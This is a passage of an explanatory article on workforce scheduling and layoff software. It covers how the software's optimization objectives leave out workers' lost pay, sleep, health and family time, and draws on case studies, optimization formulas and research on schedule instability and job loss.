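# What happens to human costs when firms delegate workforce decisions to optimizing systems

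## What workforce software decides and who bears the costs

Workforce software forecasts how much labour a firm will need and proposes or makes decisions about shifts, staffing, the pace of work or dismissal. Shops, restaurants, call centres and hospitals use it. Researchers proposed integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, for staff schedules as early as 1954, according to *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (2024). Current products also use live data, so a schedule can change with demand during the working day.

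Workforce optimization software minimizes or maximizes a stated quantity, called its objective, which is usually some version of labour cost or unmet demand. Workforce decisions can also reduce workers' income, harm their health or safety, or leave them less time with their families. Most of these human costs are not included in the objective, and a firm that hands decisions to the software has to ask what happens to them.

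### Three kinds of decision

The most familiar decision is who works when. LanguageLine Solutions, whose interpreters handle hospital visits and court proceedings by phone and video, switched to new scheduling software in 2025. Huo (2026), in *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay*, describes some interpreters then having days with gaps such as seven hours off followed by an hour and a half of work in the evening.

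Software also helps determine how many people work and how fast. The same interpreters used to have a minute or two between calls and now have a mandatory 15 seconds. Having fewer people take the same number of calls shortens the gaps, even if nobody's shift changes. Hotel cleaners have objected to software that sets the order in which they clean rooms and sends them across floors with heavy equipment.

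In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it had used AI systems, activity monitoring and algorithmic performance rankings to choose whom to dismiss in a layoff of about 8,000 people. They say the scores put anyone who had taken medical or parental leave at a disadvantage, because people cannot accumulate scores while on leave. Meta replied that people made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). No court had ruled on the claims when the article was published.

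### From a sales forecast to Friday's shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018), a study conducted inside the US clothing chain Gap, describes the steps retailers usually follow to build a weekly schedule.

The finance department forecasts the shop's sales for a week by taking its sales or customer traffic from the same week of the previous year and adjusting for business trends and the weather. A formula then converts the forecast into labour hours. Retailers keep their formulas private, but as a rough example, the Gap stores in the study sold about 125 dollars of goods per labour hour, so a forecast of 50,000 dollars would give a budget of 400 hours.

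The software then assigns those hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers according to when they have said they are available. Part-timers usually offer more time than the shop needs, so the software spreads few hours over many people. At Gap, where only 5% of sales and stock staff worked full-time, this produced a schedule that changed from day to day and week to week. Many store managers edited the schedule because the program took no account of who was good at what.

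Schedules can keep changing after managers publish them. Under just-in-time scheduling, a firm adds, moves or cancels shifts at short notice as customer traffic, deliveries or the weather change. Some retailers also use on-call shifts, for which a worker must stay free but is paid only if called in. Williams and colleagues found that customer traffic explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in payroll hours at Gap. Store managers blamed head office for much of the rest, citing deliveries that arrived early or in the wrong quantity, promotions moved at the last minute, and visits by executives.

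### The assignment step as an optimization problem

Assigning hours to people is the step where the mathematics matters most, and a small version fits in a few lines. Let $x_{es}$ equal 1 if employee $e$ works shift $s$, and 0 if not. Let $w_e$ be the employee's hourly wage and $h_s$ the length of the shift in hours. The software looks for the values of $x_{es}$ that

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{e}\sum_{s} w_e\, h_s\, x_{es}$$

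subject to

$$\sum_{e}\ \sum_{s\,\text{covering}\,t} x_{es} \ \ge\ d_t \quad \text{for every hour } t \qquad \text{(coverage)}$$

$$x_{es} \ \le\ a_{es} \quad \text{for every } e \text{ and } s \qquad \text{(availability)}$$

$$\sum_{s} h_s\, x_{es} \ \le\ H \quad \text{for every } e \qquad \text{(maximum weekly hours)}$$

$$x_{es} + x_{es'} \ \le\ 1 \quad \text{for every } e \text{ and every clashing pair } s, s' \qquad \text{(rest)}$$

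The top line is the objective, the total wage bill. In the coverage rule, $d_t$ is the forecast number of people needed in hour $t$. The availability figure $a_{es}$ is 1 if the employee can work that shift and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the legal maximum of weekly hours, and two shifts clash if they overlap or leave less rest between them than the law requires. The last four lines are limits that every acceptable schedule must satisfy, even if doing so raises the wage bill.

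Real systems optimize for different objectives. If everyone earns the same and the budget has already fixed the total hours, the wage bill is constant and the schedule depends on other goals. An Italian supermarket chain asked for schedules that minimize uncovered demand, with more weight on the more important tasks (Gusmeroli and Bettinelli, 2024, *A Mixed-integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket*). The model in *Enhancing Genetic Algorithms with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also leaves out wages and instead adds up penalties for understaffing, for overstaffing, and for making people work on days they would rather have off.

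Those charges are penalties, and the difference between a penalty and a limit decides how much protection a worker gets. Suppose the shop has published its schedule, and let $P$ be the set of assignments in it. A penalty of $p$ dollars for each cancelled shift changes the objective to

$$\sum_{e}\sum_{s} w_e\, h_s\, x_{es} \;+\; p \sum_{(e,s)\in P} (1 - x_{es}).$$

Now suppose the forecast for Friday falls, and one of the four-hour shifts is no longer needed for coverage. At 18 dollars an hour, cancelling it saves 72 dollars. If $p$ is 50, the software cancels the shift, which improves the objective by 22 dollars. If $p$ is 80, the software keeps the shift. A limit would instead require $x_{es} = 1$ for everything in $P$, so the software could not cancel any of those shifts, however much it would save.

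Limits can be impossible to meet. If the employee falls ill on Friday, $a_{es}$ drops to 0 while the limit still requires 1, so no schedule satisfies both. One rule has to be relaxed, and the designer has usually chosen which one in advance. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes a system at a municipal water utility in Japan that treats both the daily headcount and each person's weekly days off as limits. When these conflict, a second run keeps the headcount limit and replaces the days-off limit with a penalty. In a test with changed meeting dates, staff received five fewer days off in total than the limit required, and the output flagged the shortfall for a person to check.

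Care homes and hospitals both have to choose whether scheduling software can drop staff requests for particular days. The method in *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* (2025) starts by treating staff requests as limits, then removes them bit by bit until a schedule fits. At the Japanese hospital in *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025), requested shifts are mostly limits that the schedule must satisfy. A worker who reads "we take your requests into account" can't tell from that alone whether the software can drop them.

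### Who bears the cost

An external cost is one that falls on someone other than the party making the decision. A clear example is LanguageLine's scheduling of Yves Valerus, a Haitian Creole interpreter in Brooklyn with three children. She would have a regular schedule on Thursday and learn by the end of her shift that the company had put her on unpaid "mandatory involuntary time off" for Friday. Sometimes she came back from lunch to learn that the day's work was over. In the formula above, cancelling her Friday shift removes $w_e h_s$ from the objective and changes no other term.

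Valerus's pay from the company fell 18% between 2024 and 2025. Part of that was a transfer, in which the company saved a dollar for each dollar she lost. But some of her time was also wasted, which benefited nobody. With a few hours' notice she could hardly find other work or book an appointment, and the company's code of conduct barred interpreters from working for its competitors.

LanguageLine's business shrank in the same year, so the 18% does not measure the software's effect. The company told Huo that it had cut schedules to match lower volumes and was adjusting the system to make schedules more stable. Daniel Schneider, a Harvard researcher who studies hourly work, describes such software as a way for companies to shift onto workers the uncertainty that companies used to bear themselves.

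Firms bear some of the costs of unstable schedules. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that turnover cost one retailer as much as 20% of its payroll. Gap's managers also described less visible costs to them: goods that staff could not find for customers, theft from unattended parts of the shop, and up to three days of a manager's time to write one schedule. In their randomized trial of steadier schedules in 28 stores, sales per labour hour rose by about 5%. A firm that counted such costs properly would have a financial reason to cut them.

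Other costs stay with the worker. Gap loses no money when a late change to a delivery brings four people in at 3 a.m. and leaves them short of sleep, or when a shift change costs someone a babysitter's fee. Better accounting inside the firm will not fix this, so pressure has to come from outside, from a union, a client, or the fair workweek laws that some US cities and one state have passed to require notice of schedules and extra pay for late changes. A worker's costs can still become the firm's. Anna Manciano, an interpreter with eight years at LanguageLine, quit in 2025 after her income became too unstable, which left the company with a hiring problem.

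### How common the software is, and what employers gain

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on who is surveyed and which tools count. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries for the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). They counted a firm as an adopter if it had any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, including tools that allocate work schedules. Adoption rates vary widely by country, according to the OECD's summary of the results in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*

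| Share of firms with at least one tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing workers, including schedules | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Evaluating workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |

The definition includes programs that only record data about workers, so these figures are an upper limit on the use of workforce software in the narrower sense. Tools for sanctioning poor performance, the survey's closest category to dismissal, were much rarer, at 14% across all countries.

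Workers report lower figures. Hertel-Fernandez (2024) surveyed 1,273 US workers for *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*. Of these, 34% said an automated system assigned their schedules at least some of the time, and 16% said all the time. The figures for tasks were nearly the same. Automated schedules were reported by 52% of Black workers and 30% of White workers, a gap that reflects the industries they work in. Workers can overreport or underreport automation, since employers often don't have to tell them about it. In a 2026 survey by the law firm Littler Mendelson, 54% of responding US employers used AI in human resources, HR Dive reported, though that covers far more than scheduling.

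Employers have good reasons to buy these systems. The supermarket study compared three weeks of managers' schedules for 66 employees with schedules from the model. The managers left between 356 and 374 hours of demand uncovered each week, while the model left between 59 and 110. Managers also spent about six hours on each week's schedule, while the model was given one hour. The gain that should matter most to workers is that the model's schedules broke no legal or company rules, because the rules were built in as limits, while the managers' schedules broke between 544 and 744 a week. Gusmeroli and Bettinelli work for the firm that built the model, and nobody worked the schedules it produced. Still, managers who broke this many rules were not protecting workers well.

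The Japanese water utility has used its system routinely since May 2026, and preparing a monthly roster now takes an estimated two to three hours, down from 12 to 18. The system also limits the difference in weekend and holiday days off to one day across regular and contract staff. This is the best argument that software reduces favouritism, because a rule about equal shares applies even to people the manager dislikes. But managers can sometimes bypass the software. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who got a shift by going to the manager's office, although 15 others had already applied for it through the software.

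It is less clear whether the software makes decisions fairer overall. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said it improved the quality of their decisions. American managers commonly thought it reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are the opinions of managers who use the software, and the survey did not check them against the decisions.

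### Software that advises and software that decides

The water utility's program gives advice, since a member of staff checks its draft before anyone uses it. A program that takes a worker off Friday's schedule and notifies her, with no manager involved, has made a decision. Most products fall somewhere between these two, and the same product can decide more at one firm than at another.

Managers' formal power to change a software-generated schedule is a poor guide to whether it is closer to advice or an order. Store managers at one US retailer edited 70% of the schedules their software produced, which suggests they treated them as advice. Gap's managers could also change whom the software scheduled, but they could not copy the previous week's schedule forward and had to override the new one by hand. The budget of hours the software worked to was close to an order. If managers exceeded it,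 an email went around the district with their store highlighted in red.

Firms can also use the software to enforce their decisions on managers. When Gap decided to end on-call shifts, it changed the software so that managers could not enter one, and the practice stopped immediately. Carlos Aramayo, a hotel workers' union leader, told the US Senate that the effects of such software on workers "are management decisions." Someone at the firm chose the objective and the limits, even when no one looks at the schedule before it goes out.

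## Measuring the harm to workers

A firm that wants to know how software affects its workers has to start measuring before it turns the software on. At LanguageLine, pay and schedule records from the months before the new scheduling software, and from teams that had not yet switched to it, would have helped separate the software's effect on Yves Valerus's pay from the effect of falling business.

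### Drawing up the list

One workable method is to ask what a worker could lose in income, health, safety, time or family life from each decision the software can make. If the software cancels a shift, she loses the pay and perhaps a babysitter's fee. If it schedules her to open early the morning after closing late, she loses sleep.

Workers should help write the list, because they name things a manager may not think of. In *Worker perspectives on the impact of non-standard workdays*, a qualitative study of full-time workers in three sectors, people most often mentioned strained ties with family, friends and community. They also described exhaustion, weight gain, poor sleep and a lack of exercise, but few mentioned accidents. Published research adds items that no single worker could notice. *Unstable hours, unequal health* cites earlier studies linking just-in-time scheduling to material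 hardship, physical limitations and deaths in later life.

Each harm on the list then needs two measurements. One is exposure, or what the software did to the worker, such as how many of her shifts it cancelled with less than a day's notice. The other is the outcome, such as how well she slept that month. A scheduling system records exposure automatically, but the firm usually has to ask workers about outcomes.

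### Unstable schedules, distress and sleep

The best-known evidence on schedules comes from the Shift Project, sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett's continuing survey of hourly workers at large US retail and food chains. In *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* (2018; journal version 2019), they analysed answers from 27,792 workers at 80 companies. They recruited workers through Facebook advertisements aimed at those companies' employees, offered a chance to win an iPad, and weighted the answers to match the demographics of the wider workforce.

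Schneider and Harknett asked workers what type of schedule they usually had, how many days' notice they got, how much their weekly hours had varied over the past four weeks, and how much say they had in their schedule. They also asked whether, in the past month, workers had been on call, had lost a shift with less than 24 hours' notice, or had worked a "clopening", a closing shift followed by the next opening shift with less than 11 hours between them. Half had worked a clopening, 26% had been on call and 14% had lost a shift. To measure distress, Schneider and Harknett asked how often in the past month workers had had feelings such as sadness, nervousness or hopelessness, and added six answers into a score. Workers also rated their own sleep.

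Workers who had lost a shift did worse on every outcome, according to the Shift Project's brief on the published article:

| Outcome | Shift cancelled in past month | No shift cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological distress | 64% | less than half |
| Fair or poor sleep | 82% | 72% |
| "Not too happy" | 43% | 26% |

These are predictions from a statistical model that holds pay, weekly hours, age, education and several other traits constant. The gaps grow as workers face more of these practices. In the 2018 version, the share in distress was about 30 percentage points higher among workers exposed to five or more forms of instability than among those exposed to one or two.

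In Schneider and Harknett's model, ending on-call shifts is associated with a 15-point drop in distress among affected workers, while raising the hourly wage from the federal minimum of $7.25 to $11.25 is associated with a 2-point drop. The results on notice may be more useful to someone configuring scheduling software. Workers with less than a week's notice were more distressed than those with over two weeks, but workers with one to two weeks' notice were not. The first week of notice seems to matter most, at least for distress.

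These findings don't establish that unstable schedules harm workers, because the survey questioned each worker only once. Employers with steady schedules may attract healthier people. Schneider and Harknett checked for this by comparing workers within the same company, and the results held. But they could not rule out that managers give the worst shifts to people who are already struggling or out of favour. Depression could also lead to unstable schedules, if a depressed worker misses shifts and then loses her regular hours. And since each worker reports both her schedule and her mood, a bad month can affect both answers.

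Their explanation of how schedules do harm has a similar weakness. Work-life conflict accounted for 76% of the link between unstable schedules and distress, against 42% for money trouble (the shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%). But three of the four questions about work-life conflict mention the work schedule itself, for example whether it "makes it hard to be there for my family", so some of the 76% probably comes from asking about schedules twice.

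The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider, Bruey and Harknett, 2026) reviews studies of laws that forced employers to change schedules. It reports apparent gains in sleep and less material hardship, though researchers have studied those outcomes less than the schedules. A firm can therefore expect fewer cancelled shifts to help workers, but it cannot reliably predict a 15-point fall in distress.

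Newer Shift Project research extends the list of harms to workers' sleep and their children's health. Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020), in *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, surveyed more than 16,000 workers and linked unstable schedules to difficulty falling asleep, waking in the night and waking up tired. Quinn, Perez and Schneider (2026), in *Parents' precarious work schedules and children's asthma management*, counted how many of four practices a parent had faced in the past month: on-call shifts, cancelled shifts, changed shift times and clopenings. Children of parents with unstable schedules had a significantly higher risk of wheezing and of emergency-room visits for asthma (Shift Project, 2026), a difference that no employer's records would show.

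The same newsletter summarizes work by Siri Neerchal and Schneider on parents, who tended to be more stressed and to spend less time with their children when their schedules were precarious. The effects differed between aspects of the schedule, which is a reason not to combine them into a single "schedule quality" score. Workers are also harmed by conditions the software doesn't choose, such as heat. The Shift Project (2025) found that almost two-thirds of indoor food service and retail workers said they got overheated at work, and many had headaches, fatigue or nausea as a result. A scheduling system that uses only data on hours will treat a shift by the fryers in August the same as a cooler shift of the same length.

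Small differences in definition can change the results. Take a worker whose usual week is 25 hours, with a low of 20 and a high of 30 in the past month. Schneider and Harknett divide the range by the highest week:

$$\frac{30-20}{30} \approx 33\%$$

The retail study *Work attendance anxiety, precarious work schedules, and job satisfaction* divides it by usual hours instead:

$$\frac{30-20}{25} = 40\%$$

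The asthma study counts a clopening only if the gap between the closing and opening shifts is under 10 hours. A firm that changes its formula partway through a rollout can make schedules look steadier without changing any shifts, so it should choose its formulas when it takes the baseline and keep them unchanged.

### Losing a job

Dismissal can cost a worker far more than a bad schedule, and economists can measure the cost better, because governments keep records of earnings and deaths. The standard study is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, which Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published in 1993. They took quarterly earnings records from Pennsylvania for people who had spent at least six years with their employer, and compared those who left during a mass layoff with those who stayed. In simplified form, their model is

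$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \sum_k \delta_k D^k_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is worker $i$'s earnings in quarter $t$, $\alpha_i$ captures everything fixed about the worker, $\gamma_t$ captures the state of the economy, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the model leaves unexplained. $D^k_{it}$ equals 1 if the worker is $k$ quarters past losing the job, so $\delta_k$ is the earnings loss at that point. Negative values of $k$ cover the quarters before the job ended.

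Long-term earnings losses averaged 25% a year. Earnings began to fall before the job ended, and losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms. The study used mass layoffs because a person dismissed alone may already have been ill or doing badly. Comparing that person with other workers would then count the effects of those earlier problems as effects of the dismissal.

In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter linked Pennsylvania employment records to Social Security death records. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after a job loss were 50% to 100% higher than otherwise expected. For a man who otherwise had a 4-in-1,000 chance of dying that year, the risk would rise to 6 to 8 in 1,000. Twenty years later, death rates were still 10% to 15% higher. If the higher death rates lasted for life, a man who lost his job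 at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

Later researchers have shown that the estimated earnings loss depends heavily on the comparison group. In *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2018), Pawel Krolikowski pointed out that most studies compare people who lost a job with people who stayed employed throughout, which few workers can count on. When he dropped that requirement, using a US household survey, the estimated long-run loss fell from 25% to 5%. Losses also vary by country. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2023), Antoine Bertheau and colleagues applied a single method to seven European countries and found that losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times those in Denmark and Sweden.

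A Swedish study of workers whose workplaces had closed partly supports the mortality result. In *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009), Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found that men's death rates rose by 44% over the first four years. They found no longer-run effect, and no effect on women's overall death rate. A firm estimating the harm of a layoff can fairly assume a serious short-term risk for long-serving men, but it should use a wide range for any later risk.

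When software ranks people for dismissal, the employer is also choosing which individuals to lay off, a situation that mass-layoff studies deliberately avoid. Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz found in *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991) that white-collar workers whom an employer had chosen to lay off earned less in their next jobs than those whose plant had closed. They attributed the gap to other employers taking being chosen as a sign of low ability. If so, a published or widely suspected ranking could make the loss larger than the mass-layoff estimates.

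### Reviews of algorithmic management and health

Occupational health research on algorithmic management looks beyond scheduling and dismissals and, like the OECD's survey, includes tools that monitor and evaluate workers. Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest recent review, *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, as a joint project of eight European national institutes for safety at work. They screened more than 600 abstracts from 2022 to 2024 and kept 33 journal articles, plus six reports from public institutions and other bodies.

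The review describes demands on workers rising while the things that help them cope shrink. Workers have more to do in less time, less say in how to do it, and fewer chances to talk to colleagues. The review links this imbalance to stress, burnout, anxiety, fatigue and accidents.

*Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026), a journal editorial by members of the same project, summarizes the results. It includes findings from two large surveys. Among 27,250 workers across the EU, each one-unit rise in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with a 21% rise in psychosocial risks, such as time pressure and isolation, and a 16.5% rise in health problems. Among 5,141 Nordic workers, stress levels were nearly twice as high where firms used such systems intensively as where they did not use them.

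The evidence is weaker than those numbers make it look. The editorial relies on the review, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Much of the quantitative research concerns platform work, such as food delivery through an app, where software does most of a manager's job. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how intensively a firm uses algorithmic management, so "one unit" does not correspond to any setting a shop could change. Bowdler and colleagues themselves call for studies that follow workers over time. Martín and colleagues planned their own statistical analysis but found that others had already analysed the suitable European surveys.

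The reviews are most useful for their list of harms, which gives a firm good reason to ask about time pressure, loss of control and isolation. A list based only on schedules would leave these out. The reviews also report that harm tends to be lower where workers help to shape the system and understand how it works. But a firm cannot use the reviews to estimate how much harm its own software will do.

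### What a firm's own records can show

Most large employers already hold detailed scheduling data and use it mainly for payroll and legal compliance. In *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analyse such data from 20 large US retail chains, covering 280 million shifts and 1.3 million employees. The records show when managers posted a shift, whether it changed, and whether workers got the time off they asked for. Unlike survey data, these records don't depend on workers' memories or on who chooses to respond.

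Gallino and Apaolaza built 166 variables from these records and grouped them under five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether days, start times and hours resemble those of previous weeks |
| Predictability | How much notice the worker received |
| Control | How often managers approved requests for time off or changed availability |
| Physical fatigue | Short rests, clopenings and long runs of working days |
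| Fairness | Whether a worker got shorter notice, worse shifts or more refusals than colleagues in the same store |

They then used LASSO regression, a method for picking out the few variables that best predict an outcome, in this case which workers leave. In general form, it chooses weights $\beta_j$ that

$$\text{minimize} \quad \text{prediction error}(\beta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{166} |\beta_j|.$$

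The second term is a penalty. A variable keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, so raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer variables. When two variables move together, such as short notice and late changes, LASSO may keep one and drop the other, so a weight of zero does not show that a practice is harmless.

Longer notice generally went with lower turnover. Chains that gave two to three weeks' notice lost around 5% of workers a month, compared with 7% to 8% at chains that gave less than a week. If every worker faced the same risk each month, a chain losing 5% would keep 54% of its staff over a year, and one losing 7.5% would keep 39%. But one chain kept its monthly losses below 4% with 12 days' notice, while another with similar notice lost workers at nearly twice the rate. The chain with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds of requests for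 schedule changes.

The scheduling factors that mattered also varied by retailer. Short rests drove turnover in busy grocery and convenience stores, while fairness and consistency mattered more in fashion and cosmetics. Part-time and newer staff reacted most to short rests, long runs of days and shifting start times. At two of the retailers, scheduling had almost no effect on turnover. Gallino and Apaolaza advise such firms to look at pay, promotion, leadership and job design.

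These are predictions, and a chain that gives long notice may also pay better or train its managers better. Gallino and Apaolaza recommend testing changes in a few stores before extending them. Such a test would give a firm much stronger evidence about its own workers than any comparison of 20 companies.

### Workers who suffer and stay

Turnover alone is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a schedule costs each of two cashiers 60 dollars a week in lost pay and childcare. The first leaves because she can easily find a similar job, but the second stays because she would lose the health insurance that covers her son. Only the first cashier appears in the turnover data, although the schedule harms the second just as much.

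A worker leaves when the harm $D_i$ exceeds $C_i$, what she would lose by going. A firm that looks only at who leaves can tell whether $D_i$ is above or below $C_i$, but not how large it is. In a recession $C_i$ rises for nearly everyone, so fewer people quit even if schedules get worse. Fewer also quit in a town where every employer schedules the same way, because a worker would gain nothing by leaving. This may explain the two retailers where scheduling had almost no effect. Their workers may have had nowhere better to go, though they may also have been content with their schedules.

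Research on weekly hours suggests that turnover can miss harm to workers. Zhang estimated how schedules affect the risk of quitting using instrumental variables, a technique that relies on schedule changes whose causes affect quitting only through the schedule. Adding more shifts without notice and varying shift times raised turnover, but swings in weekly hours did not. Yet in Schneider and Harknett's survey, workers with larger swings in hours reported more distress and worse sleep. A firm that relied only on Zhang's result would treat these swings as harmless, even though they may be making its workers ill.

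The evidence on this is mixed, though. Farkas, in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability*, used records from small businesses and found that highly variable hours strongly predict turnover, as does working fewer hours than scheduled. Farkas reports a correlation, whereas Zhang tries to identify a cause, and the two may be studying different kinds of worker. Gallino and Apaolaza found that short rests had stronger effects on turnover in lower-income areas, which suggests that poorer workers do not always stay in their jobs. Leaving does not necessarily end the harm, because a precarious job can start a process in which one disadvantage leads to the next, as Choper, Schneider and Harknett (2019) describe in *Uncertain Time*.

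The danger is greater if a firm includes turnover in the software's objective. A system that minimizes predicted resignations may give the worst shifts to the people least likely to resign, such as the cashier with the sick son. Turnover would fall, but the total harm could stay the same or rise.

So a firm needs to survey the workers who stay. A short anonymous survey, run before the firm starts using the software and every few months afterwards, can use Schneider and Harknett's questions on distress and sleep. An outside body should hold the answers, because workers who fear losing hours won't admit to a manager that they are struggling. The firm can then compare each team's average answers with the exposure shown in its schedule records, without learning about any individual's health.

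Firms can also use payroll data to measure what workers lose, though they rarely look at it that way. For each worker, the firm subtracts the hours she worked from the hours she was scheduled, leaves out any time she chose to take off, and multiplies the remainder by her hourly wage. The result is the pay she lost because the firm cut her shifts. At 18 dollars an hour, a worker who loses two four-hour shifts in a month loses 144 dollars in pay.

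The table below lists the main harms, who bears each one, and the record that would reveal it. Several do not appear in any record that employers normally keep.

| Harm | Record that would reveal it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost to cancelled or shortened shifts | Scheduled minus worked hours, times the wage, excluding leave the worker asked for | Worker and household |
| Unsteady income | Month-to-month change in each person's take-home pay | Worker and household |
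| Poor sleep and exhaustion | Rest between shifts, from clock-in times; survey questions on sleep | Worker |
| Psychological distress | Anonymous survey with a standard distress scale | Worker and family |
| Time pressure, loss of control, isolation | Breaks and gaps between tasks, from system logs; anonymous survey | Worker |
| Injury and heat illness | Injury log, first-aid visits, temperature readings | Worker; employer in part, through insurance and absence |
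| Lost family time and wasted childcare | Changes made after the schedule came out; survey on work and family | Worker, children, relatives who step in |
| Worse health of workers' children | None at the firm; outside studies of families | Children, parents, whoever pays for their care |
| Unequal treatment | Notice, refused requests and unpopular shifts, compared across workers in the same store | Workers who get the worst shifts |
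| Turnover | Leaving dates, with reasons from exit interviews | Employer; worker, if there is a gap between jobs |
| Lower earnings after dismissal | Government wage records, or a follow-up survey of former staff | Former worker and household; public funds, through benefits |
| Higher risk of death after dismissal | Employment records linked to death records, usually by outside researchers | Former worker and family |

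## How harms drop out of the objective

A firm can measure its workers' lost pay and poor sleep and still schedule them with software that accounts for neither. A harm affects the software's choice only if someone has included it in the objective or set a limit on it. Otherwise, two schedules with the same wage bill rank equally, even if one leaves half the staff exhausted.

### Where the harm gets lost

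Harms often drop out of the objective because nobody records them. Karolina Yermak, a Russian interpreter at LanguageLine, had an hour without work one morning. "So what am I supposed to do with that hour?" she asked when she spoke to Huo. A record of paid hours doesn't distinguish that hour from the one before her day began. Availability forms lose information in a similar way. In the assignment formula, $a_{es}$ is 1 both for a student who likes working on Sundays and for a mother who ticked Sunday only because she needed the hours, so the software has no basis for assigning the shift to the student instead.

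Other harms do appear in a firm's accounts, but in a budget that the scheduling objective leaves out. Suppose cancelling a shift saves 72 dollars in wages but raises the chance that the worker quits by three percentage points, and replacing her would cost 3,000 dollars. The firm then loses an average of 90 dollars to turnover, 18 more than it saves. But if head office pays for recruitment, the shop's own figures still improve by 72 dollars.

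Households and public programs pay for some of the rest. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the union trying to organize LanguageLine's interpreters, surveyed 117 of them for *LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out* (2025). Three-quarters relied on family or friends to get by, and another 14% relied on public assistance. These percentages may not apply to the company's other interpreters, because the union is a party to the dispute and reached only about 3% of the workforce, partly through worker networks.

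Averages hide harms that fall on a few people. If 19 members of a team lose 5% of their pay and the twentieth loses 70%, the average loss is about 8%. One part-time interpreter at LanguageLine lost over 70%, according to Huo. An objective that adds up wages has the same problem, because cancelling ten shifts for one cashier saves as much as cancelling one shift for each of ten cashiers on the same wage.

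A proxy can also hide a harm by standing in for something broader. LanguageLine evaluates interpreters on "adherence", or how closely they keep to their scheduled time on the phones. CWA's *Speaking of Safety* (2026) describes automated reprimands for logging in or out a minute early. One interpreter in the 2025 survey described having no break between calls after telling a caller that their child had died. Taking three minutes to recover would lower her adherence but might well improve the next call. The Meta employees' scores, which they said counted leave as low output, are another such proxy.

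### An on-call shift in numbers

Suppose a shop needs two extra workers on half of all days, but learns whether it needs them only two hours before opening. On the other days it has no useful work for them. A shift pays each worker 80 dollars. The shop can guarantee both workers a shift every day, or put both on call and pay them only when it calls them in.

Suppose also that a public subsidy covers each worker's childcare on the days she works, but not on other days. A worker who isn't called in loses 80 dollars in pay and the 30 dollars she owes the sitter. She gains some free time, worth 20 dollars to her because it comes too late to plan anything. Her loss, $\ell$, is

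$$\ell = 80 + 30 - 20 = 90.$$

The shop compares the average daily wage bill under each arrangement:

$$\text{guaranteed: } 2 \times 80 = 160 \qquad\qquad \text{on call: } \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 80 = 80$$

The shop chooses on-call shifts. Over 250 days it saves 20,000 dollars while the two workers lose 22,500, so together they are 2,500 dollars worse off. If the shop counted the workers' losses as its own, it would use on-call shifts only when the loss $\ell$ was below 80 dollars. But $\ell$ appears in neither of the sums above, so the shop makes the same choice whether the loss is 90 dollars or 900. Requiring the shop to pay each uncalled worker could change that choice.

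The childcare subsidy determines whether on-call shifts cost the workers more than they save the shop. Without it, a worker would pay the sitter 30 dollars whether or not she was called in, so her loss from an uncalled day would be 60 dollars. The shop would then save more than the workers lost, though the workers would still be much worse off than with guaranteed shifts. Whether the practice is wasteful overall therefore depends on facts about households that no shop has in its scheduling system.

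A real lawsuit concerned almost the same arrangement. In *Ward v. Tilly's, Inc*, Edmon (2019) set out a former employee's allegations that the retailer Tilly's made workers phone in two hours before an on-call shift to find out whether to come, and paid them nothing if they weren't needed. The California appeal court held that such shifts trigger "reporting time pay", which employers owe to people who report for work and are given none to do. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, the court said the employer could turn workers away "without any financial consequences." According to LexBlog, the court listed among the burdens on workers that they had to commit to childcare or elder care anyway and forgo other jobs and classes. The ruling allowed the case to proceed, and no trial had yet tested the allegations.

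### Effort moves to what the firm measures

Firms faced a version of this problem with human employees long before they had scheduling software. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a bonus for test scores may lead teachers to teach more basic skills at the expense of curiosity and writing.

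In the two-task version, the worker divides her effort between a task the employer measures and one it cannot. She receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ dollars for each unit of measured output. If measurement is accurate and she does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2 \, \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

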